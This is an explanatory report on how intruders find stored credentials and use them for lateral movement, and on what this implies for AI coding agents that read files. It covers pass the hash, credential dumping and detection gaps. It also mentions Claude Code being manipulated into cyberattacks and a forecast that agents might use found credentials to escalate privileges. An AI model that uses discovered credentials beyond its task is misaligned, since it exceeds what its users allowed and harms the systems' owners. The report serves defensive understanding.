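# Discovered credentials and lateral movement: what intrusion tradecraft shows, and what it predicts about AI agents that read files

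## How a secret on one machine opens another

Lateral movement means going from one computer or account to another inside a network after taking control of the first. It is a routine stage of intrusions, and much of it involves no attack on software. The intruder searches the files on a machine they already control, finds a password, key or token, and uses it to log in to the next machine. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what intruders do, notes that using legitimate credentials and the network's own tools may be stealthier than installing remote-access software.

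In everyday security usage, a credential, or secret, is anything that proves an identity to a computer system. A discovered credential is one that someone found by reading through a system they could already access, rather than by guessing it, buying it or tricking its owner into giving it up. Intruders have long relied on discovered credentials, and so have the testers companies hire to imitate them. AI agents that write code and manage documents can now find the same secrets, because they read the same files, often with the permissions of the person who started them.

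### What a login proves

Authentication is proving who you are to a system, and authorisation determines what that identity may do. When a hospital receptionist logs in, the system authenticates her, then authorises her to see appointments but not prescriptions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* of digital identity defines authentication as the process by which a claimant proves "possession and control" of something tied to an account, and thereby shows that they are the account's owner. Ownership is inferred from possession and control. A server can check that the right string arrived, or that the right key produced a signature, but it usually cannot check how the sender got the string or the key. If the check succeeds, authorisation then works as designed, whoever the sender is, and an intruder acts, in ATT&CK's recurring phrase, "as the logged-on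 user".

The usefulness of a copied secret depends on its kind. A copied password works as well as the original, so a well-built server stores only a password hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. When a user logs in, the server hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who takes the hash should then have to guess passwords until one produces the same hash. Some Windows login protocols, however, use the hash itself in the calculation that proves identity, so an intruder who has the hash can log in without learning the password. MITRE lists this as a separate technique, "pass the hash".

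A private key is the secret half of a linked pair of numbers. The other half, the public key, can be shared with anyone. An administrator might keep the private key on a laptop and put the public key on forty servers. In a typical scheme, the server sends a random value, the laptop signs it with the private key, and the server verifies the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper can't capture it. The scheme gives much less protection against someone who can read the laptop's disk, because a copy of the key file works as well as the original. It helps to protect the file with a passphrase or to keep the key in separate hardware that signs without releasing it.

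*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for bearer tokens, defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The string that a calendar app sends with each request, so that it doesn't have to ask for your password again, is commonly a bearer token. The sample token in the standard expires after 3,600 seconds, which makes it a short-lived credential, meaning one that stops working by itself within minutes or hours. The FIDO Alliance's *DBSC DPOP as complementary technologies to FIDO authentication* (2025) warns that until a token expires, whoever has it can continue to transact as the user who logged in.

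Expiry limits how long a token works but not what it can do in that time. It works very well against old copies in backups and logs, but an hour is a long time for a program that can read a token and present it a second later. The same sample response in the standard also contains a refresh token, which is used to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire, so a file that holds both may give access for much longer than an hour. The FIDO Alliance's paper describes a stronger remedy, which is to bind the token to a device or a private key so that the token alone doesn't work elsewhere. That protection fails if the token and its key are both in readable files, because a thief can take both.

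Single sign-on lets a user open many applications with one login. Recent incidents at major cloud providers have centred on intruders' ability to steal, alter or forge the tokens it relies on, according to *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for federal agencies.

The obvious defence against a copied password is a second factor, which is additional proof based on something you have or something you are. A code from the bookkeeper's phone is one example. A second factor normally protects only the login, so an intruder with a stolen session cookie (the token a browser keeps so that you stay logged in) can get past it because the session has already passed the check. It also requires a person to supply it. A service account, which a program uses for a job such as backing up files every night, often has no second factor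 because nobody is there when the program logs in.

### A settings file on a laptop

Suppose an employee of a small firm opens a malicious attachment, and an intruder gains control of the laptop. The laptop is the foothold, the first machine or account the intruder controls, and it gives the intruder only the employee's ordinary rights. The intruder finds a folder of old reporting scripts. The scripts need to query the customer database, so a settings file in the folder contains the database's user name and password. The intruder uses them to log in to the database, a step called lateral movement.

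The administrator who set up the database also set up the backup server, and gave both the same user name and password. The intruder logs in to the backup server with the pair found in the text file. A backup account must be able to read every file to copy it, and to overwrite files to restore them. The intruder now has rights that the employee never had, over machines the employee never used. Gaining more rights than one started with is called privilege escalation.

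Each part of the story is ordinary. Attacks that use known passwords rely mainly on the reuse of one user name and password across several systems, according to another of MITRE's catalogues, which describes attack patterns. It also mentions configuration files as a source of these passwords. Moving from one machine to the next is often easy, too. In *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, which reports on guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Grooten (2018) compared the inside of many networks to an open-plan office and wrote that firms had become good at guarding the perimeter but often forgot about what was inside it.

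### Reading a secret and using it

The intruder in this story read a password and then used it, and different people could have prevented each step. Reading it depended only on the laptop's file permissions. Using it on the backup server worked only because the password was current, the server accepted connections from the laptop and required only a password, and the account had useful permissions. The intruder also had to decide to try the password, which is a separate decision from opening the file.

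The employee could control the backups, though nobody at the firm had decided to allow it. One person let the employee read a folder, someone else saved a password in it, and the administrator reused that password. No list of the employee's permissions would have shown this access, because it came from the combination of those three actions. Across a whole network, such combinations form a credential graph, a map of which identities can read which systems and which credentials are stored on them.

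Reading a secret and logging in with it also leave different traces. A login normally produces an entry on the machine that accepted it. Reading is harder to notice because programs open files constantly, so the detection advice in MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) concentrates on unusual processes or unauthorised users accessing sensitive files. A coding agent that opens a project's settings file fits neither description. Once a secret has been read, tightening the file's permissions doesn't affect the copy, so the owner has to change the secret.

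### Why secrets lie around

Carelessness explains some of this, but a program that runs unattended must get its password or key from somewhere it can read. Encrypting the file doesn't remove the problem, because the program then needs a decryption key, which must also be somewhere readable. Special hardware can help, as can short-lived credentials that a cloud platform issues to a running program, but these take work to set up, and older software may not support them. ATT&CK advises organisations not to keep credentials in the Windows registry, the operating system's central store of settings. If software must keep them there, it recommends limiting the permissions of the accounts concerned.

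People also automate a task and forget it. When an employee leaves, somebody usually remembers to close the account, but a script has no leaving date to prompt anyone to revoke its access. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* reports that access keys and service accounts live longer than they should more often than not, and that modern enterprises have up to 100 machine identities for each human one. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so the ratio deserves some caution, though the mechanism is easy to believe. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, also from a vendor, uses the term "identity debt" for the buildup of long-lived, shared secrets in a system over time.

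Many of the other secrets on a machine are stored for convenience. Browsers, operating systems and password managers save logins so that users don't have to retype them, and MITRE lists these stores, along with plain files and command histories, among the places intruders search. People also paste passwords into support tickets, and ATT&CK records that one group, Nimbus Manticore, obtained credentials from its victims' internal ticketing systems.

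The spread of AI agents is adding to the number of credentials left in files. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article by two identity specialists at NIST, says that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. It adds that such keys and tokens often end up unprotected in configuration files, logs and markdown files, the plain-text notes in which developers write instructions for people and, increasingly, for agents.

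### Who goes looking

Criminals use credentials found on one machine to get into others for money. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* records that the group FIN6 moved through a victim's network with credentials stolen from systems where it had gathered user names and password hashes, and that FIN7 harvested administrators' credentials for the same purpose. State-backed groups do it for espionage or to prepare for sabotage. Volt Typhoon, which the US government attributes to China, has taken credentials stored insecurely on network appliances, the routers and firewalls at the edge of an organisation. Penetration testers do it with the owner's written permission, to find the openings before attackers do. MITRE's catalogue includes some of their tools, such as Pacu, which tests Amazon cloud accounts and can search build settings and server templates for sensitive data. The catalogue also includes an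 intruder who used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to do the searching during a breach of Mexican government systems.

### Agents that read files

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a system that can make decisions and take action with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. A file-reading agent can list and open files with the permissions of the account it runs under. Coding assistants are the most common kind, and their settings show how their makers think about reading files.

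Claude Code's Manual mode starts with read-only permissions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent can run simple viewing commands without asking, but asks before editing a file, running a test, or using its file tools outside the folder where the user started it. A command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start by default in Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. OpenAI's Codex has a similar "read-only" setting, which lets the agent inspect files but requires approval to edit them or run commands.

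Claude Code also has a sandbox, a limit that the operating system enforces on shell commands. It is off by default. When it is on, commands can write only to the working folder and a few other places. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, commands could by default read the entire computer except certain denied folders. According to the current version, preventing commands from reading the home folder requires an additional setting. The agent's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules.

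So the defaults restrict writing more than reading. That makes sense for preventing accidental damage, since reading a file doesn't change anything. It is less obviously sensible when the file contains a database password, which the agent could then use to access the database. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the sandbox, saying that without limits on the network as well as on files, a compromised agent could send out the keys used for remote login.

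NIST's specialists go further and warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may "find orphaned credentials to escalate privileges". Orphaned credentials are ones that no one looks after any more. The specialists offer this as a forecast and cite no case. Booth and colleagues ask industry how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. For a backup program, an administrator can list the folders it copies. But if an agent has a broad task and a whole home folder to read, the files may contain credentials that grant further permissions nobody meant to give it. How far those permissions reach, and whether read access in effect lets the agent change things, depends on what the files contain, what other systems accept, and whether the agent tries the credentials it finds.

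## Secrets in files, command histories and the Windows registry

The intruder who found a database password in a settings file was using a technique that MITRE calls Unsecured Credentials (T1552), which means searching a compromised system for poorly stored secrets. MITRE divides the technique into eight narrower entries according to where the secrets are found: files, the Windows registry, shell histories, private keys, cloud metadata services, Group Policy preferences, container interfaces and chat messages. An agent that reads files can come across several of these in ordinary work.

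### How MITRE compiles the catalogue

ATT&CK grew out of exercises on MITRE's own network. In a research programme set up in 2010, one team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed common names for what intruders do, as Strom, Applebaum and colleagues recount in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018). The first version, from 2013, dealt mainly with Windows, and MITRE published the catalogue in 2015 with 96 techniques. The current version, 20.1, is an update to version 20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026. Its main part, which covers company networks and cloud services, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

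In ATT&CK, a tactic is the intruder's reason for doing something, and a technique is the means. Credential Access, the theft of account names and passwords, is a tactic, and Unsecured Credentials (T1552) is a technique that serves it. A sub-technique is a more specific way of carrying out a technique. Most pages also list procedure examples, sourced instances of a named group, campaign or program using the technique. Lateral Movement is a separate tactic, so ATT&CK lists finding a password separately from using it to log in elsewhere. An example under T1552 may therefore record that an intruder took a password without recording whether it worked.

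MITRE's analysts draw the examples from public material, such as security firms' reports, conference talks, blogs and samples of malicious software. They don't base what they write about groups on leaked or classified documents, so readers can check the source of each claim. Strom and colleagues tell analysts not to assume an intruder used a technique unless the report states it or nothing else could explain what happened.

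An analyst files an example under a sub-technique if the report is specific enough, or under the parent technique if it is too vague, and should never file it under both. The eight examples on the page for the parent technique, T1552, are therefore mixed, and include Volt Typhoon's thefts from network appliances, Nimbus Manticore's use of ticketing systems and the campaign against the Mexican government.

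### Files

People write passwords in documents for themselves, and teams keep shared lists of them. Administrators put passwords in configuration files so that one program can log in to another. Developers type them into source code, and they can remain in the finished program. During intrusions in Australia, the group Leviathan collected credentials embedded in software on its victims' devices. MITRE also lists backups and saved virtual machines as places where credentials are found, since a copy of a whole computer includes its secrets. Logs can contain passwords too, because they record the commands that start programs, and those commands sometimes include a password.

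The access such a secret gives depends on the program it was meant for. A database password gives access to the data, and a cloud key may give access to a company's storage and servers. In 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It collected keys from the standard files where Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud tools keep their logins, and it took developers' tokens for npm and the code-hosting site GitHub. A thief can use a token that permits publishing to release software under the developer's name.

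Credentials kept in standard locations are easy to steal automatically. One program in the catalogue, TeamPCP Cloud Stealer, checks more than 50 file locations, which requires no understanding of the files. The group FIN13 instead obtained administrators' credentials by browsing local files, and Scattered Spider looks for documents that describe where a firm stores its credentials. An AI agent can also search by reading, because it can follow a note saying that the old server's password is in last year's handover document.

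Some files contain a secret that lets its holder make new credentials. In 2025 intruders exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software and read the keys the server uses to check that certain data is genuine. They could then forge data the server would accept. Fixing the flaw wouldn't have shut them out unless the owner also changed the keys.

An ordinary account can normally read its own home folder and whatever other people have left open to it. It usually can't read other users' home folders or the system's file of password hashes. These limits protect a user's files from colleagues, but not from a program running under that user's account. Shared network folders are often more exposed, because people widen access to solve an immediate problem and rarely narrow it again.

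MITRE recommends restricting shared folders to the people who need them, banning passwords in files, training developers and administrators, and searching for stored passwords before an intruder does. Only the search deals with passwords that are already stored, and whoever finds one should change it as well as delete it. Somebody will probably store the new password in the same place unless the program that used the old one gets another way to log in, such as a short-lived credential.

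Instead of using a file, developers often store secrets in environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps the secrets out of the project folder, but a program usually passes its environment variables on to any program it starts. An agent launched from a developer's command window can therefore inherit the developer's keys without opening a file. Shai-Hulud collected secrets from environment variables, and MITRE includes them in the matching entry of ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

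### Command histories

A shell, the program in which a user types commands, keeps a history of earlier commands so that the user can repeat them. On Linux and macOS, Bash and Zsh write this history to a file in the user's home folder at logout, typically keeping the last 1,000 commands. On Windows, PowerShell keeps one history that disappears when the session ends and another that lasts. The older Command Prompt keeps no lasting history.

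Passwords end up in command histories because many programs accept them as part of a command. An administrator in a hurry types the server's name, the user name and the password on one line, and the shell saves it. Anyone who reads that line knows which server and account the password opens. Nobody chose to store the password, so asking staff where they keep their secrets won't reveal it. A history of 1,000 commands can go back months for someone who uses the shell only occasionally.

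Administrators and any program running under a person's account can read that person's history file, but other ordinary users normally can't. The only procedure example on MITRE's page is Kinsing, malware that attacked container systems and searched Bash histories for credentials. Kinsing also looked for private keys, which are useful alongside a history because the history often shows which machines the user logs in to, and the keys may give access to them.

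The mitigation is to configure the shell to save no commands, or to leave out the sensitive ones. Turning off the history removes a convenience for users and a record of what happened for investigators. If a PowerShell user turns saving off and then on again in the same session, PowerShell saves everything typed in that session, including the commands the user meant to keep out. Turning off saving doesn't delete the existing history file, so someone has to clear it. It is simpler to let the program ask for the password, since the shell records the command but not the reply.

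AI coding agents now leave histories too. According to *Blacklight* (2026), from the security-testing firm SpecterOps, the local records of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI can reveal what a user was working on and which outside systems were involved. Unlike a shell history, which contains only commands, an agent's record may also include their output. If the agent opens a settings file, any password in it may end up in a second file that the developer doesn't know about.

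### The Windows registry

The registry has one part for the whole machine and another for each user. Programs save passwords in it so that people don't have to type them again. Administrators also set some machines, such as a screen in a reception area, to log in automatically after a restart, which requires Windows to have the password stored.

Four of the ten procedure examples involve passwords for email or remote access. StrelaStealer, a program that steals email logins, searches the registry for the mail user name, server and password saved by Microsoft Outlook. TrickBot took credentials saved by PuTTY, a program for logging in to other machines. An intruder who can read a mailbox can also get into the owner's other accounts, because other services send password-reset links there. An automatic-logon password gives access to the machine it is stored on, and may also work on every other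 machine that the administrator set up the same way.

An ordinary account can read its own part of the registry and much of the machine-wide part, but the areas that hold password hashes are reserved for the system. Some programs encrypt the passwords they save, often with a key that Windows ties to the user's login. This protects the passwords from other users and from someone who steals the disk, but a program running as the same user can generally have Windows decrypt them.

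The registry is harder for an agent to read than a text file. Windows locks the registry's files while it is running, so an agent normally has to run a command or call a Windows function to read them, rather than just opening them. Requiring approval for commands therefore protects the registry more than it protects a settings file in a project folder.

Keeping passwords out of the registry removes the problem, and MITRE also advises owners to search for any already stored there. A reception screen that must log in automatically can use an account whose only right is to show the display.

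### Private keys and Group Policy

People keep private keys on disk because remote-login programs expect to find them there, usually in a standard folder inside the user's home directory. An intruder may use a key to log in to other machines or to decrypt files already collected, such as email. A well-configured system lets only the owner read the key, but an agent working for the owner has the same access. Keeping the key in separate hardware is safer than relying on a passphrase, because an intruder may record the passphrase as the owner types it, or copy the key and try guesses elsewhere.

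MITRE's page on private keys includes one of the clearest examples of discovered credentials leading to lateral movement. A group called Rocke, which mined cryptocurrency on victims' machines, used the keys on an infected machine to spread its mining software through the rest of the network. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the Russian group APT29 took a key that decrypted the certificates a login server uses to sign tokens. Anyone with such a certificate and its private key can sign tokens in other users' names.

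Administrators use Group Policy to send settings to all the Windows machines in a domain, which is a group of machines that an organisation manages together. A feature called preferences could also set the password of a local account on each machine. It stored the password in a shared folder that every domain user can read. Microsoft encrypted the password, but the key became public, so MITRE warns that any domain user can decrypt it. The password often belongs to a local administrator account that exists on many machines, so an attacker with an ordinary employee's account can quickly gain control of those machines.

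A 2014 patch stops administrators from storing new passwords in Group Policy Preferences. It doesn't delete the old files, so administrators must search the shared folder for them, remove them and change the passwords. The criminal group Wizard Spider found credentials in Group Policy on a network it had broken into. SpecterOps recommends managing local administrators' passwords with a Microsoft tool and using service accounts whose passwords nobody has to handle.

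### Cloud services, containers and conversations

A virtual machine rented from a cloud provider can usually query a metadata service for information about itself, which can include credentials for other cloud resources, such as a storage area. The service exists partly to keep secrets out of files. risk3sixty, a security consultancy, quotes Amazon's explanation that the service supplies temporary, frequently changed credentials so that customers don't have to write long-term ones into their programs.

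MITRE ATT&CK warns that anyone who can use the virtual machine, even from an ordinary account, can query the service. The credentials expire, but an intruder who is still on the machine can request new ones, so expiry mainly stops someone who has copied a credential and left. Owners can switch the service off where no program needs it, disable its less secure versions, or use a firewall on the machine to restrict who can reach it. Where a program does need the service, they can limit what the credentials give access to.

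Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, can also expose credentials. The interface that manages them can show logs containing passwords, and Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running large numbers of containers, stores secrets for the programs it runs. Reading those secrets requires permission, but an intruder inside a container may already have it through the service account that Kubernetes attaches to the container. If the program has no reason to contact the interface, MITRE suggests disabling that service account. This closes the route completely, which most of the mitigations for files cannot do.

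Secrets get into chat messages because people paste them there. An engineer asks for access, a colleague sends a password or key, and the message stays in the channel for anyone who joins later. Email and project-tracking tools have the same problem. According to MITRE, the group LAPSUS$ searched Slack, Teams, Jira and similar tools for credentials to use in lateral movement and privilege escalation. The remedies are searching for exposed secrets and training people not to share them. Deleting a message hides the secret, but somebody may already have copied it. An agent connected to the company's chat can search every channel its user can read, while an agent that can open only local files won't see these conversations unless someone has exported them.

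No sub-technique covers the network appliances that Volt Typhoon searched. Routers and firewalls store passwords in their configuration. Ordinary employees have no accounts on these devices, but administrators often back up the configuration to a file server, where anyone who can read the backup may be able to get the passwords.

### Detecting unusual access

Since version 18 of ATT&CK, MITRE has divided its detection advice into two levels. ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, explains that a detection strategy gives the general approach and its analytics give the logic for each platform. The strategy for T1552, MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Access or Search for Unsecured Credentials Across Platforms* (2025), has seven analytics. On Linux, the analytic looks for unauthorised users or unusual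 processes reading command histories, key folders or the file of password hashes. (A process is a running program.)

MITRE leaves each defender to define "unusual" by supplying a list of suspicious programs, a list of sensitive locations and a time window in which reading several sensitive files suggests automation. This works well for a container, which is built to run a known program, so if anything else reads its secrets, something is probably wrong. A developer's laptop has no such fixed pattern. An agent looking for the cause of a failed test may open dozens of files in a few seconds, and some may well be on the sensitive list.

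*First Time Python Accessed Sensitive Credential Files* (2026), a detection rule from the security firm Elastic, treats the first time a Python program opens a sensitive credential file as a strong sign of compromise, on the grounds that legitimate Python programs don't typically do so. That assumption was reasonable when people wrote small programs for fixed purposes, but it is weaker now that an agent can write and run a Python script on the spot.

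Sophos, another security firm, examined a week of data from its customers' Windows machines and found Claude Code, Cursor and Codex setting off rules written to catch human intruders. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reported that the agents' ordinary work included decrypting credentials saved in browsers and listing the contents of the Windows credential store. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes some of the activity as indistinguishable from what an active intruder might do. Because the finding is about alarms, it doesn't show how often an agent went on to use a credential outside its task.

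Defenders can exempt known tools from detection rules or watch them more closely, and Elastic does both. Elastic's *Suspicious Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) API Request* exempts helper processes of the code editors Cursor and VS Code, which reduces false alarms but would probably also hide a request from a hijacked extension running in either editor. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) looks for AI tools that open credential files. As of January 2026, it couldn't detect such reads on Linux, only file creation. Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* (2026) covers reads on Linux but leaves out users' home folders, where developers keep most of their keys.

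MITRE's strategy for files takes a better approach by linking the reading of a credential file to what happens next, such as a login with the credential. That would distinguish an agent that only opened a settings file from one that used the password in it. It wouldn't settle every case, because a developer may have asked the agent to run a test that logs in to the database. A defender would also need to know which logins the task required, and file and login records alone don't include that information.

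Companies often measure their defences by the share of ATT&CK techniques that their tools can detect. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues question whether that share is a suitable measure of security. A case study summarised in *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, used Volt Typhoon's behaviour to show that high coverage on paper can hide gaps in what the rules catch. For example, a company could count T1552 as covered even if its rule for that technique never checks home folders.

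### The catalogue as evidence

The number of procedure examples varies greatly between places. The table also lists the access a program would typically need to reach each place.

| Place | Procedure examples | Access typically needed |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 44 | Open files |
| Private keys | 23 | Open files |
| Windows registry | 10 | Run a command or call a Windows function |
| Group Policy preferences | 5 | Open files in a shared network folder |
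| Cloud metadata | 3 (in an early 2025 copy) | Send a request from inside the virtual machine |
| Shell history | 1 | Open files |
| Container interfaces | 1 | Call the interface with sufficient permissions |
| Chat messages | 1 | Use an account on the service |

The example counts don't show that intruders search files 44 times as often as shell histories. Of the 44 examples under files, 25 describe programs, and several of those cover only what a program can do. The examples also aren't independent. LaZagne, a freely available password-finding tool, has its own example and appears in five others because four groups and another program used it. At least one example, for the group ShinyHunters, seems misplaced because it describes taking personal data from databases and doesn't mention credentials.

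Analysts also classify similar things differently. Kali365, a criminal phishing kit that searched mailboxes for keys, is listed as an example under files, even though the chat-messages entry covers email. The Nimbus Manticore example, which involves ticketing systems, could arguably have gone under chat messages too. *Module 0*, a MITRE training course (Pennington, 2024), gives an example of two analysts who map the same material and agree on three techniques but differ on others.

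The sources are a bigger limitation. Pennington reports that security vendors wrote 92 per cent of the reports behind the examples for groups, the press 5 per cent and governments 3 per cent. Vendors learn about intrusions from their own products and from victims who hire them, and they have a commercial reason to write about whatever is new. They have little reason to report that an intruder found an old password in a history file, and the intruder may leave no trace of doing so. The single example for shell history is therefore weak evidence that intruders rarely search it.

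Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. They also allow a technique into the catalogue when researchers have published it but nobody has reported an intruder using it, so an entry doesn't prove use. A procedure example for a group or campaign is much better evidence because it cites a report that readers can check. For files, those reports run from 2014 to 2026 and cover spies, thieves and automated worms. These reports establish that secrets lie in readable files and that many kinds of intruders look for them.

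The catalogue isn't enough to show how much attackers achieve by reading files, because it doesn't count searches that found nothing or passwords that no longer worked. Rocke's entry is unusual in recording how the group used the keys it found.

Counting techniques reveals little about AI agents in particular. In 2025 a state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into attacking targets around the world with little human help. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) counted 30 techniques in that campaign, about the same number as for many actors it rated medium risk. The campaign differed in that the AI chose and carried out successive steps itself. ATT&CK had no technique for that when Anthropic published its analysis in June 2026, but Version 20 has since added techniques that focus on AI.

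## Secrets in process memory, and how found credentials are used elsewhere

A running computer also keeps login material in memory, and an intruder with enough rights can copy it. ATT&CK calls this OS Credential Dumping (T1003) and lists it separately from searching for secrets stored on disk. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2017), the intruder normally obtains a password hash or a plain-text password and can then use it for lateral movement.

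### Why a running computer remembers logins

An employee who signs in to Windows may then open a shared folder, a mailbox and an internal website, each on a different server that requires proof of identity. Single sign-on saves the employee from retyping the password for each one, so the computer must keep something it can use to prove the employee's identity. Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication* explains that, for this purpose, a part of Windows called LSASS (the Local Security Authority Subsystem Service) stores credentials in memory for every user with an active session.

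LSASS can hold an NT hash, which is the standard Windows password hash, or Kerberos tickets, which are temporary proofs of identity issued by a domain's login server. It can also hold the password itself in reversibly encrypted form. When someone logs in with a smart card, LSASS keeps the card's PIN in plain text along with the account's NT hash. If an administrator makes the card compulsory, Windows replaces the hash with a random one. Nobody can guess a password from the random hash, but Microsoft says it doesn't change, so a stolen copy could stay useful for a long time.

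Tickets expire, but the computer may keep a longer-lasting secret for renewing them. Microsoft's *Credentials Cache*, which describes Windows 2000, says that the system kept a key derived from the user's password so that it could replace a ticket that expired during a session.

LSASS also keeps credentials from remote desktop sessions, scheduled tasks and background services until the session closes or the computer restarts. A busy server may therefore hold the credentials of several administrators and service accounts at once.

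Some of the credential data Windows stores is much less useful to a thief. Windows keeps a value for checking an employee's password so that they can sign in when their laptop can't connect to the domain. Microsoft says no other computer will accept this value as proof of identity, but a thief can still test password guesses against it.

### Who can read another program's memory

An operating system gives each program its own area of memory and checks the rights of any program that tries to read another's. Without that check, one user's game could read passwords from another user's browser on a shared computer. LSASS runs under the Windows system account, so an intruder needs administrator or system rights to read its memory, according to MITRE ATT&CK. On Linux, searching the memory of every program requires the rights of root, the administrator account.

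An agent running under an ordinary employee's account can therefore open the employee's files but not the memory of LSASS, which requires administrator rights on the machine. Intruders still want the secrets in that memory because they often belong to other people whose accounts work on other systems. MITRE lists dozens of groups that have taken credentials from LSASS. According to MITRE ATT&CK, the intruders in the destructive 2025 attacks in Poland tried to do this and also tried to reuse password hashes to get into other systems. The ATT&CK entries don't record whether either attempt succeeded.

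The main defence on Windows is Credential Guard, which moves secrets from LSASS to a separate process and uses hardware virtualisation to isolate them from the rest of Windows. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* says that even malware with administrator rights can't extract the secrets it protects. It has been on by default since Windows 11 version 22H2 and Windows Server 2025 on devices that meet the requirements, so MITRE's description of it as off by default is out of date for those devices. It doesn't cover the Pro edition of Windows, and an upgrade doesn't turn it on if an administrator had explicitly disabled it.

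Credential Guard also doesn't protect some secrets, including local account passwords and the Kerberos tickets for individual services. It can't stop a program from recording what the user types. Microsoft warns that it doesn't prevent malware on a computer from using the privileges that come with a credential. The isolated process has to keep answering legitimate requests for proof, or single sign-on would stop working.

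A program that an employee starts can usually open the employee's shared folders without seeing any secret, because Windows handles the authentication. An AI agent that the employee starts therefore doesn't need to find a credential to reach anything that single sign-on already covers. Isolation makes the credential harder to copy and use from another machine, but it doesn't block this access.

### Running programs that appear as files on Linux

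On Linux, an intruder doesn't always need administrator rights to read credentials from memory. *Yama*, in the Linux kernel documentation, calls it "particularly troubling" that a user can examine the memory of any of their own processes. An intruder who takes over someone's chat program could extract credentials from the same person's browser or remote-login session. The optional Yama security module limits this. By default, it lets a program attach to another, as a debugger does, only if the first program started the second or the second has given permission. Some sensitive programs, such as the one that holds a user's private keys for remote login, refuse such access themselves.

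Even with Yama enabled, a program can normally read the environment variables that any other program under the same account started with. Linux makes these variables available in a file for each running program. According to the Linux manual pages, opening that file requires permission to "read" the process (*proc_pid_environ(5)*, 2026), and Yama limits only the more dangerous "attach" operations (*ptrace(2)*).

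Suppose a developer starts a web server in one window, with the database password in an environment variable, and starts a coding agent in another. The agent doesn't inherit the password, because the web server isn't its parent. But it may still be able to read the password by opening a file that shows the server's environment as it was at startup, so deleting the variable once the server has read it doesn't normally help.

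The agent fails the access check if it runs under a different account without special privileges, and normally also if it runs in a container with its own set of user identities. systemd, which starts background services on many Linux systems, can pass secrets to them without using environment variables. These measures don't help much if the agent runs as root on the same system, since root can read every program's memory and environment.

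### Logging in with what was found

Three ATT&CK techniques describe what an intruder does with a found credential. Valid Accounts (T1078) means using an account that already exists. Remote Services (T1021) means logging in through a service that accepts connections from other machines, such as remote desktop or SSH, the usual remote-login system on Linux. Use Alternate Authentication Material (T1550) means proving identity with something such as a hash, ticket or token instead of the password or other original proof. A single login can involve all three, as when an intruder opens a remote session with an administrator's stolen ticket.

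How far a login reaches depends partly on the type of account. A local account exists on one machine, while a domain account is held in a central directory, so the same user name and password can work on many machines. MITRE ATT&CK's *Remote Services* (2017) adds that domain credentials may also open cloud services and the software that manages an organisation's virtual machines. An intruder with access to that management software could control many servers without logging in to each.

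MITRE is particularly concerned about overlapping permissions. For example, an employee's account might have administrator rights on one test server where a cloud administrator also runs scripts. Someone using the employee's account could then get the cloud administrator's credentials.

The espionage group Suckfly used credentials it had taken from memory to move through a victim's network "as though they were the legitimate account owner". Former employees' accounts are especially convenient for intruders because the owners are no longer there to notice strange activity.

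MITRE suggests looking for logins at odd hours, from unlikely places, or by service accounts that don't normally log in that way. These signs are useful against an intruder in another country, but much weaker against an agent on the developer's own laptop that uses a found password during working hours. A company could still notice a backup account logging in from a laptop for the first time, but only if it knows which machines the account normally uses.

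Requiring a second factor at login is the most direct defence against a found password. MITRE recommends one for every kind of account, including local accounts. Administrators have to disable older login methods that don't support a second factor, or an intruder can use those instead. The second factor can still fail, because people sometimes approve a login request on their phone that they didn't make. Companies can also limit which machines accept remote logins and which accounts may use them, and on SSH they can restrict a user to particular programs. The accounts that need the widest access, such as those for backups and software updates, are the hardest to restrict.

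### Why a hash or ticket can replace a password

Much of the authentication material in memory comes from logins that have already succeeded. MITRE ATT&CK's *Use Alternate Authentication Material* (2020) explains that systems cache it so that users don't have to enter their password and other factors again. Someone who steals it can skip those steps too.

Pass the hash works because of how some login protocols use the password. In NTLM, an older Windows protocol, the server sends the user's computer a random number, called a challenge. In simplified form, the calculation is:

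h = H(p)

r = F(h, c)

Here p is the password, H is the hash function, h is the resulting hash, c is the challenge and F is a function that combines h and c. The user's computer sends back the response r. The server, or the domain's login server on its behalf, already has h, so it does the same calculation and compares its result with r.

The protocol uses the password only to produce the hash, so anyone who already has the hash can calculate the right response to any challenge. The protocol does keep the password off the network, and because the challenge changes each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old response. A longer password is harder to guess, but it doesn't help once someone has stolen the hash.

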